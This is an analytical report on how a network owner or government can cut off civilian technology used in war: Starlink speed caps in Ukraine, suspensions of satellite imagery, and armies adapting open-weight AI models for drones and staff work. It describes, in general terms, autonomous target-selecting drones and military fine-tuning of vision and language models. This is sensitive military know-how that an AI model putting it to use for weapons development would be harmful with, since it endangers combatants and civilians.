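On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry announced that the service had returned to normal. Ravid (2026) reports in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* that the ministry's monitoring had recorded stable connections at speeds above 400 kilometres an hour. The ministry credited direct talks and Zelensky's firmness, while Zelensky credited public attention. Ukraine does not seem to have found a technical way round the speed cap in the ten days it lasted.

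### The reported return in November

On 12 November Zelensky said that troops had seen "significant disruptions" for several days along the whole front and in occupied territory. He called them systematic speed restrictions (Cook, 2026, *Ukraine hit by new "systematic" Starshield restrictions, says Zelensky*). American envoys had met President Vladimir Putin in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that Washington might have slowed the service to pressure Kyiv during the talks. One official claimed that every mission was failing (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*).

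A SpaceX official denied it, telling Altman (2026) in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, "This is false," and "There has been no change." Zelensky said the next day that SpaceX had denied any restrictions and blamed connection problems on a technical issue, an explanation he did not believe. By his account, the company conceded less than RBC-Ukraine's later report of its explanation suggests. The evidence for a November cap therefore comes almost entirely from the Ukrainian side, although it includes soldiers as well as the president. Two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the limits were still in place.

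SpaceX's denial could be literally true if the October limits were never fully lifted. Himes wrote on 20 November that he understood SpaceX had restored "some" of the service, and he asked which parts of Ukraine were receiving it. That is hard to reconcile with the full restoration that Ukraine announced in October, unless the tests behind that announcement did not cover the occupied areas.

The cap came at a bad time for Ukraine, whose prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August. Zelensky blamed the cap for successful attacks on electrical substations. But with such an increase, more drones would probably have got through even if Ukraine had fast interceptors, so the damage to the grid is not a reliable measure of the cap's effect. The Institute for the Study of War expected the limits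 to put more strain on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles.

Trump said on 16 November that he had not heard of any new restrictions on Starshield (EconoTimes, *Trump Says He Has Not Heard of Ukraine's Reported Starshield Limits*, 2026). On 24 November Zelensky was still complaining in an interview that limits on its use in occupied territory were hampering air defence (The New Voice of Ukraine, *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*, 2026).

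### Who decided

| Date in 2026 | Who | Account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, decides any limits | Stanciuc |
| 15 October | Two US officials and a Western official | The order came from inside the White House | The Straits Times |
| 15 October | A senior US official | The president never made such a request | The Straits Times |
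| 16 October | A source of The Telegraph | Musk and Trump were both involved | Stanciuc |
| 20 October | Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | SpaceX could impose limits under its terms of service | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
| 21 October | Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Decisions on access rest with SpaceX | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
| 24 October | Musk | SpaceX throttled the service to enforce its terms | CBS News |
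| 12 November | SpaceX | Nothing has changed | Altman |
| 16 November | Trump | He has not heard of new limits | EconoTimes |

Several of the October accounts could all be true. According to Reuters' sources, Defense Department leaders received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. The sources did not say who in the White House had decided this or who carried it out. SpaceX could have made the change at the government's request and justified it by its own terms. The denial on Trump's behalf covers only Trump, and the White House did not answer Reuters' question about other officials. A senior Ukrainian official said that Kyiv made its own inquiries in Washington on 14 and 15 October and was also told that the White House had decided.

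Musk's statement of 24 October is the most useful because he had earlier blamed the government. After it, there is little doubt that SpaceX changed the setting. His justification is harder to accept, because he accused Ukraine of using the civilian system for lethal attacks, yet the cap applied to Starshield, which SpaceX sells to armies. Perhaps some Ukrainian units had obtained Starshield speeds on terminals not entitled to them, which would explain why he spoke of a "loophole", but SpaceX has not published evidence of this. Himes argues that the contract lets SpaceX use its commercial satellites to provide the service but does not let it alter the service on its own.

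The contract would probably settle that point, but lawmakers have had little success getting anyone to explain it. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. He first suggested that they ask the under secretary for policy, whose office called the disruption a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force. The inspector general then declined the case, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Himes said his staff had asked SpaceX for a briefing several times and received no substantive response, and he threatened to stop supporting funding for the systems SpaceX is building for the government.

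In their letter of 13 November, the senators asked SpaceX to explain by 30 November who had approved each restriction, on what authority and when it took effect. No reply seems to have become public by early December, so it remains unclear whether a government official asked for the October cap, whether the contract allowed it and whether SpaceX brought it back in November.

### Substitutes for a network someone else controls

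The October cap took effect across the country overnight, and it gave whoever ordered it a means of pressure that took almost no effort to use and was easy to deny. In February, SpaceX had used the same power against Russian terminals, to Ukraine's benefit.

In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's Starlink access while pressing Kyiv for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. The next month the US government suspended Ukraine's access to some satellite images. Poland was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service, and its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk replied that there was no substitute for Starlink.

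He had a point. The nearest commercial equivalent is OneWeb, a network of about 650 low-orbit satellites owned by the French company Eutelsat. In April 2025 Ukraine had tens of thousands of Starlink terminals, while Eutelsat said it had fewer than 1,000 terminals there and hoped to add between 5,000 and 10,000. Germany was paying for the Eutelsat service. The European Union is planning its own secure network, IRIS², but does not expect full service until about 2030.

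Ukraine is also building its own satellite communications system. GomSpace, the Danish manufacturer, says the first satellite is in orbit. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, has described plans for a network of 100 with no foreign "kill switch". Altman notes that Ukrainian officials concede the system will not come close to replacing Starlink. By November a major Ukrainian arms maker was reconsidering how far its future products should depend on SpaceX.

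These projects cannot help the interceptor crews this winter, so Ukraine has to keep asking for the limits to end. In the long term, the limits may hurt American companies. In a letter to the White House on 23 October, members of Congress from Silicon Valley warned that customers abroad would conclude that American technology was unreliable or subject to arbitrary government interference. They noted that the European Commission and India already aim to reduce their reliance on it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Russia is likewise working on Rassvet in response to its own cut-off.

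An army that depends on a hosted AI model can replace it much more cheaply than Ukraine can replace Starlink, because it can download an open-weight model instead of launching satellites.

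## Satellite imagery: licences, resale and government suspension

Ukraine also depends on American companies for satellite images, and in March 2025 the US government cut off part of that supply. Cutting off images takes effect more slowly than cutting off Starlink, because customers keep the images they have already downloaded.

### How customers buy an image

A customer can pay an operator to photograph a place, which the industry calls tasking, or buy a picture from the operator's archive. Tasking provides a current picture, but the customer has to wait for a satellite to pass over and, if it carries an ordinary camera, for a clear sky. Radar satellites, such as the ICEYE one that Ukrainian donors paid for, also work at night and through cloud. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the European company Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars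 for a high-resolution image. Tasking can cost a few thousand.

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 30 centimetres, about the sharpest that commercial satellites offer, a car is some 15 pixels long and an analyst can usually tell a tank from a truck. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at a resolution of 10 metres, in which a car cannot be seen but a burnt-out warehouse can.

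The American company Planet Labs has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the world's land once a day. Its main American competitor, Vantor (formerly Maxar), is known for sharper images of selected places. Planet's high-resolution images are usually available a few hours after the satellite takes them, according to Al-Monitor (2026). *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* (Werner, 2026) describes a faster delivery, staged as a demonstration at a Vantor staff meeting. A satellite photographed the venue, and the picture reached the company's portal 13 minutes later. Paying customers probably wait longer.

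Many buyers get satellite images from online marketplaces or resellers instead of directly from the operator. One reseller, the American firm Apollo Mapping, sells images from both Airbus and Vantor. An operator that sells through intermediaries may not know who ends up with its images, much as DJI did not know who was flying its drones.

### What the images showed in Ukraine

In late February 2022 Maxar published pictures of a Russian military column about 60 kilometres long on the roads north of Kyiv. After Russian troops left the town of Bucha a month later, the Russian government claimed that Ukraine had staged the bodies in its streets. The New York Times found bodies in the same positions in Maxar images from March, when Russian troops still held the town.

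Ukrainian forces used commercial satellite images to follow Russian troop movements and check the damage from their own strikes, according to AFP's *US halts commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv* (2025). Volunteer analysts studied many of the same images. In 2023 Maxar, which sells such images, promoted a study by T. X. Hammes of the US National Defense University that called Ukraine's near-constant view of its territory a game-changing capability. A Maxar employee had helped with the study. Ukraine was also receiving secret American intelligence, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much the commercial images contributed.

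### Whether Russia bought pictures of its targets

American operators control access mainly by checking their customers. Maxar said it had stopped all cooperation with Russian organisations, including intermediaries. Planet said it supplied responsible organisations such as governments, humanitarian groups and news media. Both said that they vetted clients thoroughly, that US law had prohibited transactions with Russia since February 2022, and that they obeyed it.

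They were responding to suspicions that the Russian military was getting their pictures anyway. In March 2024 Graeme Wood reported in The Atlantic that a Ukrainian military source had noticed satellites photographing places that missiles hit days or weeks later. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian insider suggests Russia’s precision strikes rely on US satellite imagery*, another satellite sometimes then took a second picture, perhaps to check the damage. ITC.ua explains that operators keep archives of ordered pictures with dates and coordinates, so anyone can look for such patterns. Customers placed at least nine requests for images of the airfield at Myrhorod in the week before Russian missiles struck it on 2 April 2022.

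The price of an image would not have deterred Russia. Mind.ua's *US satellite companies may have sold data to Russia* puts it at a few thousand dollars, compared with about $1 million for the missile it might guide.

Molfar, a Ukrainian agency that investigates using public sources, examined 321 cases and found that in 277 of them someone had ordered an image of the exact location a few days before the strike, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Satellite cos. sell images of Ukrainian locations later targeted by Russian missiles* (2024). Eight companies, including the Chinese firms 21AT and SpaceWill, did not respond to the findings. Euromaidan Press (2024) reports that Molfar also ran an experiment and concluded that Russian buyers could get images despite the sanctions. Orders went through marketplaces and resellers, which made the end buyer hard to trace.

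Molfar's 277 cases are 86 per cent of the total, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how often people ordered pictures of the same places when no missile followed. Suppose that customers with no link to Russia ordered an image of a site at random times, on average once every two and a half days. About 86 per cent of strikes would then come within five days of an order by chance alone. Newspapers, allied governments and the Ukrainian army all had reason to order pictures of Ukrainian airfields, so this rate is plausible for the most closely watched sites, but much less so for an ordinary factory. A fair test would compare orders before strikes with orders for similar places that Russia did not hit.

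Even an unusual burst of orders does not identify the customer. Jack O'Connor, who teaches geospatial intelligence at Johns Hopkins University, told Wood that the data fitted the Ukrainians' suspicions but could not prove a causal link. According to Nordot, Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, said the Russians had used commercial images before and that all countries, including Ukraine, buy them. The order data make it likely that Russia bought some images through intermediaries, but cannot show which operators' images it used or which strikes depended on them.

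The evidence against one Chinese supplier is more specific. In January 2023 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Spacety China, which it accused of providing radar images of Ukraine to a Russian technology firm, Terra Tech, for the Wagner mercenary group. The Treasury named a supplier, an intermediary and a user, none of which the order data show. Such sanctions can block a company's dollar payments and deter its Western partners, but they cannot stop its satellites from taking images of Ukraine. In May 2026, according to CJR, the United States imposed sanctions on three more Chinese firms for providing images to Iran. One of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024.

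Ukraine tried to limit sales as well. In May 2024 it announced an agreement with satellite companies to restrict the distribution of images of its territory. It did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the agreement had any effect.

### Shutter control

Since 1992 every American operator of imaging satellites has needed a government licence. The licence can require the operator to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. The current rule took effect in July 2020 and is published in the eCFR, the official online text of US regulations, as *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020).

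The Commerce Department sorts satellite systems into three tiers according to who else sells comparable images. A system is in Tier 1 if foreign companies sell them, Tier 2 if only American licensees do, and Tier 3 if nobody else does. Only operators in Tiers 2 and 3 must comply with "limited-operations directives", which temporarily restrict what they photograph or distribute. The secretary of defence or the secretary of state decides that a directive is necessary, and the commerce secretary issues it. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2017), an agreement between five departments and agencies reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out this procedure. While a directive is in force, the operator must give the government immediate access to any part of its system.

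The power weakens as foreign competitors improve, because the Commerce Department moves an American system to a lower tier once they can match it. The analyst Brian Weeden told Breaking Defense (2020) that the new approach would force the security agencies to adapt their operations instead of permanently restricting companies. Every licence still bars the operator from distributing images of Israel sharper than those already on the market. According to Breaking Defense, the government has also barred operators from photographing a list of sensitive areas unless they meet certain conditions, including giving 48 hours' notice.

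As of May 2026, the US government had never formally invoked shutter control, according to CJR. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon took the simpler option of buying exclusive rights to the pictures from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution (KeepTrack (2026)). Nobody could repeat that purchase now, with hundreds of commercial satellites from many countries in orbit.

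### The suspension of March 2025

The US government used its power as a customer against Ukraine too. Its Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD) programme buys commercial images and gives American agencies and selected allies accounts to download them. Ukraine had such accounts. After Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, Washington halted military aid and then intelligence sharing. On 7 March the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the programme, confirmed that it had "temporarily suspended" Ukraine's access.

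The first reports described a much broader ban. Militarnyi's *Maxar Cuts Off Ukraine’s Access To Satellite Imagery* said the State Department had prohibited American companies from supplying satellite data to government or private users in Ukraine. Users had received only a brief notice that Maxar was responding to "an administrative request". Maxar then said the suspension covered Ukrainian accounts in GEGD and did not affect its other customers or contracts. DW's *Ukraine updates* (2025) corrected its story to match. Maxar's narrower account is probably right, because the agency that suspended the accounts described the suspension in the same way.

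The distinction made little difference to some Ukrainians. CyberBoroshno, a community of volunteer analysts, lost the main Maxar service it relied on, probably because it had been using accounts that the American programme paid for. To buy the images itself, it would have needed money and a new contract during a war.

On 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, Washington agreed to resume intelligence sharing, so the suspension probably lasted days. It is less clear when the image accounts reopened. Meanwhile, Ukraine could turn to suppliers outside the programme, such as ICEYE, or to its European allies. France's defence minister had said on 6 March that his country was ready to share its own intelligence. There is little evidence of how well these sources replaced the lost accounts. CJR reports that the episode led more governments to ask companies such as Vantor about getting their own satellites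 and image supplies.

### Images of the Iran war

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. On 6 March Planet put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, and a few days later it lengthened the hold to 14 days and extended it to Iran. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, starting with those from 9 March. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all providers to do this, and Planet described the step as voluntary in its email. The company said it would still release some images case by case.

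Vantor, by contrast, said that no government had mandated its limits on who could order new images of the region or buy existing ones (The American Bazaar (2026)). It also said it would not delay images for journalists (The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*), but CJR found that it stopped releasing Gulf pictures to the media within days. Both companies have large contracts with the US military and intelligence agencies (GIJN, *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026)), so an informal request from Washington carries weight.

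A request also suited the government better than a directive. Tier 1 operators would not have had to obey one, and under the 2020 changes any restriction must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An indefinite hold on images of a whole region would have been hard to defend under that standard.

Planet's satellites kept photographing the region during the hold. Software on the company's platform masked the pictures from customers, according to SatNews (2026), so Planet could release them later. In early July it restored images of almost 800 sites in Iran, InternetUA reported, citing a BBC investigation. Analysts could then see damage to missile facilities, airfields and naval bases that the hold had hidden for nearly four months.

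In October, Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* told customers that for six months the company had been unable to deliver high-resolution images of much of the Middle East and parts of Europe and North America, though these zones had recently shrunk. Yet on 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet's limits were still in place and also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) reports that the US House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate image companies that hold government contracts.

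The hold kept Planet's images from its customers, and resellers applied similar restrictions, but it is much more doubtful that the hold protected American troops. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American vendor, and several outlets reported that Iran was getting targeting data from Russia and images from China. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* relays a similar claim by a Saudi analyst. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of the same areas (NEWSru.co.il).

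Iran published satellite images of its strikes on American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how Washington Post reporters used 128 of them to document damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites. The reporters checked 109 of the pictures against Sentinel-2 images. Washington still had some influence over European suppliers, and Kelevitch reports that by July the EU's export-control system had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman at American request.

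Journalists and aid groups lost more than Iran seems to have. Reporters had used early Planet images to investigate the strike on a school in Minab that killed about 175 people. A US military investigation later found American forces responsible. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought embarrassment over such findings probably explained the indefinite hold. Others who spoke to CJR suspected the same, but the American agencies involved declined to comment or did not respond, so the motive remains unproven.

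### How long an image stays useful

Lair also argued that Planet's two-week delay had already solved the targeting problem. Trucks and mobile missile launchers can leave within minutes of the satellite passing over, and aircraft may fly off the next day. A missile aimed using an old picture may therefore hit an empty field. The same picture can remain useful to war crimes investigators and historians for years, so a delay harms them less than it harms soldiers.

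The suspension of March 2025 therefore became more damaging to Ukrainian forces with each day it lasted. They kept every image they had downloaded, and a month-old picture of a Russian refinery would still show where its storage tanks stood. But pictures of troop positions went out of date quickly, and without a new image crews could not easily tell whether a strike had worked.

Old images are enough for much of Russia's bombing, because power stations and apartment blocks do not move. Kyiv Post reports that a buyer can get archived high-resolution images of such places, with dates and coordinates, without facing many questions. An operator that cuts off a suspicious customer can deny it only new images, which matter most to an army hunting moving targets or checking the results of its last attack.

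## Open-weight models in military use

An army that downloads an AI model keeps it, as it keeps a satellite image it has bought. The image goes out of date, but the army can retrain the model as its needs change. Armies have retrained two very different kinds of open model.

Vision models find objects in pictures. The best known, the YOLO family, draw a box around each object they recognise in a video frame and label it, for example as a car or a person. The smallest version of YOLOv5, released in 2020, has about 2 million parameters and runs on a computer that a drone can carry. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a language model, has about 117 billion parameters. Armies want language models for drafting reports, translating and searching documents.

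Military use of vision models is better documented than that of language models, because the other side takes apart crashed drones that carry them. The evidence on language models comes mostly from documents such as tenders, research papers and job advertisements.

### From a public model to a fielded tool

Developers start by choosing a model that does roughly what they need and runs on hardware they can get. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, among Russian civilian developers in mid-2025, large companies relied on Russian models such as GigaChat, while start-ups and research groups preferred open-weight ones, including Llama, the French Mistral, the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek, and Saiga, a Russian-language adaptation.

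Developers adapting a public vision model for military use need military examples, because the model was probably trained on thousands of images of cars and very few of tanks under camouflage nets. In mid-2025 Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered a database of the losses that drones had inflicted on Ukraine. Its software links every video to the pilot's personal number, which makes results harder to fake, and the footage is also used to train AI. Ukrainian companies train on footage from their own operations, social media posts, and selections from the defence ministry's data that they can use only inside a protected military system.

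Developers then adapt the model, usually by fine-tuning it on these examples. With language models, they often leave the weights unchanged and connect the model to a searchable store of documents, so that it answers from the relevant passages. More than a third of Russian AI job advertisements mentioned this technique by mid-2025. Models usually have to be adapted more than once, because the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage. The Russian company Kronshtadt sells Mushtra-E, a system that lets air bases and field units retrain vision models on their own drones' footage without sending the images to anyone else.

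The adapted model has to be small enough for the machine it will run on. Developers can shrink it by storing each parameter less precisely, which makes it somewhat less accurate. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 at 4 bits. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one. Ukrainian firms avoid much of this work by starting with small models, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers in early 2025.

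Finally, engineers connect the model to a camera, an autopilot and the mechanism that releases or detonates the weapon. Several Ukrainian companies sell this as a module that fits many types of drone, a chip with the software already installed. They encrypt the software because the enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks. So a firm that has built on freely available software puts its own control inside the product, as DJI did.

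### Drones that find their own targets

Most drones with AI on board still attack targets that a person has picked. Russia began using machine vision for this in the second half of 2023 with the Lancet drone, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The operator marks a vehicle, and the drone stays locked on to it even if jamming cuts the radio link. This did not always work. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

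Bondar traces the Lancet's software to a civilian product. One operator said he could switch on a feature called "Ira" during the final approach. The Lancet's maker, ZALA, sells almost identically named software, IRRA, for drones that inspect pipelines and look for fires. The evidence for the link is the similar name and one interview, but such reuse would be ordinary. The cheaper Molniya has a simpler system that follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without recognising what it is.

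The Russian V2U, by contrast, may choose its own targets. It carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive for 40 to 60 kilometres, and a petrol version flies more than 100. It reportedly runs YOLOv5 on its Nvidia module. The best evidence for its independence comes from Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered drones. Those from June and July 2025 had mobile network modems through which an operator could have controlled them, but those from October and November had no means of communication. The later drones measured their height with a laser and navigated without satellite signals.

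A drone without a radio cannot receive an operator's approval to attack during flight. It could still be flying to a target that someone chose before launch, using its computer only to navigate by camera. The case that V2Us select their own targets therefore depends on how they behave, and the evidence for that is weaker. In May 2025 seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it and attacked together. But observers on the ground could not see the flight plan, and V2Us recovered during the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group.

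V2Us also seem to fly in formation, and Bondar infers that they may do so by recognising the coloured markings on one another's wings. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, which seems fair for the version without a modem but too strong for the earlier one. Bondar says that the drone identifies vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion. These cues would not let it tell a soldier from a civilian, and Bondar reports that its attacks have caused civilian casualties.

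### Has the AI revolution on the battlefield arrived?

The Institute for the Study of War judged on 2 June 2025 that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Machine vision was still unreliable. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested it for almost two years called it "raw" and said that small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Both armies had turned to fibre-optic control instead.

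The institute already knew of a drone that matches the V2U, but did not name it. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these a day, in groups of two to six, and they needed no operator to approve the strike. The institute treated this as testing. But if the reported rate was right, Russia was launching 900 to 1,500 a month, at least twice the roughly 400 reported in September 2025 for the Lancet, one of its best-known weapons.

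Later evidence changes the judgement on machine vision more than on autonomy. Every Molniya variant in mass production now has a homing system, according to Bondar, and by September 2025 Russia was reportedly launching several times as many Molniyas as Lancets. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic 2026) reports that Ukraine's Bumblebee drones, which complete the last part of an attack themselves, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025 and thousands since. Machine vision was therefore in large-scale use within months of the institute's paper, and perhaps slightly before it.

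Russia probably has a weapon that chooses its own targets, since one version of its V2U drone has no modem, but it is unclear how many of that version it has launched. *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries*, a US Army paper from December 2025, still described Russia's use of AI weapons as "varied, but insufficient". The institute's judgement on autonomous targeting has held up reasonably well.

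### Ukraine's open-source vision software

Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision software and existing models because this is quick and cheap, which matters for a drone that will fly once. Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Its policy was to have a person decide whether to attack.

Manufacturers and officers told CSIS that onboard software could recognise targets at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in good conditions. They also said that drones steering themselves over the last stretch hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, against 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control. CSIS summarises this as three to four times more likely to succeed, but the quoted ranges imply three and a half to eight times. Some of the people who supplied the figures were selling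 the product, and the figures clash with the complaint about 500 metres. Part of the difference may be due to the type of aircraft, because the same manufacturer said that homing generally worked on fixed-wing drones and struggled on quadcopters. The software does seem to reduce training, since soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

Ukraine also uses a system called Griselda to extract intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications, though it is unclear which language models it runs on. Interviewees said AI had replaced 99 per cent of the human labour in this kind of text analysis, though they again had reason to be enthusiastic.

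### Language models in the Russian army

The summaries of both CSIS studies of Russia state that developers there adapt open-weight models for military use. Bondar's drone study lists Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. The study of command systems adds YOLO and says the models run on closely controlled computers inside the organisations that use them. The Russian army had reason to want that control, because in early 2025 a tampered version of AlpineQuest, a hiking app its troops used for maps, was secretly sending out their locations.

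The detailed text of the command study supports a narrower claim about language models. On a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven equipment), Russian military writers rate their vision technology at 6 to 9 and their text analysis at 1 to 3. No language model was certified for operational use. The list of language models comes from civilian job advertisements, from which CSIS infers that the army "will likely" draw on the same tools. Government bodies, defence firms and banks already run models on their own machines because Russian law restricts where their data can go.

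CSIS also monitored more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed, where engineers discuss military projects. The channels may well contain better evidence than the study describes, but its published claim that Russian units use adapted language models is an informed forecast. There is demand for such models, since Russian commanders and their staffs spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents.

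### Chinese papers, tenders and a combat vehicle

The first widely reported Chinese case was ChatBIT, a military question-and-answer assistant based on an early version of Llama. Researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described it in a June 2024 paper that Reuters reported on that November. They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogue records, a very small data set by the standards of language models. There was no sign that any unit had received the assistant.

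Chinese buyers soon had strong models from their own country. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 (DroneXL, 2025), and in February the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. DeepSeek's AI powered it, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2025). A month is too short to design a military vehicle, so Norinco probably added the model to an existing one. Officials also had an interest in showing off both products together.

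Taiwan News reports that the same investigation found about a dozen tenders that year in which bodies linked to the Chinese military named DeepSeek. Other projects involved packs of robot dogs and drone swarms that track targets. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the private intelligence company Recorded Future, judges that the Chinese military "very likely" adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025 and is probably using them for intelligence work. That judgement rests partly on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public sources, which the contractor had a commercial interest in making.

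The most detailed evidence appeared in November 2026 in a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the purchasing notices it cites:

| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu | A military office network, with local adaptation |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
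| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models | Writing software and AI agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training range, including "intelligent attack" |

These notices record what the military wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify any live operation that used the models. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the inquiry began as an investigation of American companies that build on Chinese models. Its chairmen want wider restrictions on such models, but buyers have little reason to exaggerate in notices written for suppliers. The May notice is the strongest evidence of demand for open-weight models, because it required four model families to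 work entirely offline, which is possible only with downloaded weights.

The committees also said that people associated with a Chinese military cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, helped write the risk management framework for open-weight models that Tse and colleagues published.

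Keeping weights private does not fully stop this kind of borrowing. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that researchers had used the outputs of hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train Chinese ones. The review covered more than 80 papers and patents, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. A provider can close an account but cannot recall the outputs it has already sent.

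### American models on computers without the internet

Much of the US military's classified work happens on air-gapped computers, which aren't connected to outside networks. Open-weight models suit these computers, as they suit the Chinese office network, because users can install them locally. The US military reportedly uses Llama, and since August 2025 it has also been able to install an OpenAI model, gpt-oss, on such machines. In November 2025, WIRED reported that the American company EdgeRunner AI had fine-tuned gpt-oss on military documents to make an assistant that needs no cloud connection, and that the Army and Air Force were about to test it.

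Three months from release to planned tests is quick for the Pentagon, where, according to Ruzic, programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. An office assistant is far easier to adopt than a weapon, since a reader can catch mistakes in a summary before they do harm.

### How long adoption took

| Model | Released | Early military use on record | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
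| YOLOv5 | June 2020 | V2U drone, by mid-2025 | About 5 years |
| Llama | February 2023 | ChatBIT paper, June 2024 | About 16 months |
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Norinco P60, February 2025 | About 1 month |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Planned US tests, November 2025 | About 3 months |

The intervals seem to shrink quickly, but they are hard to compare because the table mixes a wrecked drone, a research paper, a product launch and a planned test. Academic papers take months to appear, while a company can announce a product the day it works. The YOLOv5 figure is probably far too long, because armies could have used the model for years without leaving a public trace. The DeepSeek figure could be too short if Norinco used an earlier version. A cautious reading is that a military organisation can now start working with a new open-weight model within a few months of its release, much faster than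 armies adopted consumer drones. However, there is little public evidence of how long any of these projects took to reach ordinary units.

### What policy overlooked, according to *Mind the Gap*

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that governments have been watching for the wrong military uses of AI. Policy has focused on whether large general-purpose models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while armies were already using AI for surveillance and finding targets. Their examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal data to select targets in Gaza. They concede that none of the three is a general-purpose model, but fear that commercial models will be used in the same way. They cite a proposal to use OpenAI's image generator to help Pentagon computers interpret battlefields.

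*Civilian Technology on the Ukrainian Battlefield as a Guide to Controlling Open-Weight AI Models* argues that controls on AI models have been poor. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Almost no model had reached that threshold when the paper was written, and it argues that computing power is a bad measure of what a model can do. It also questions restricting the release of weights, since attackers can recover training data, or train an imitation, using only a hosted model's answers.

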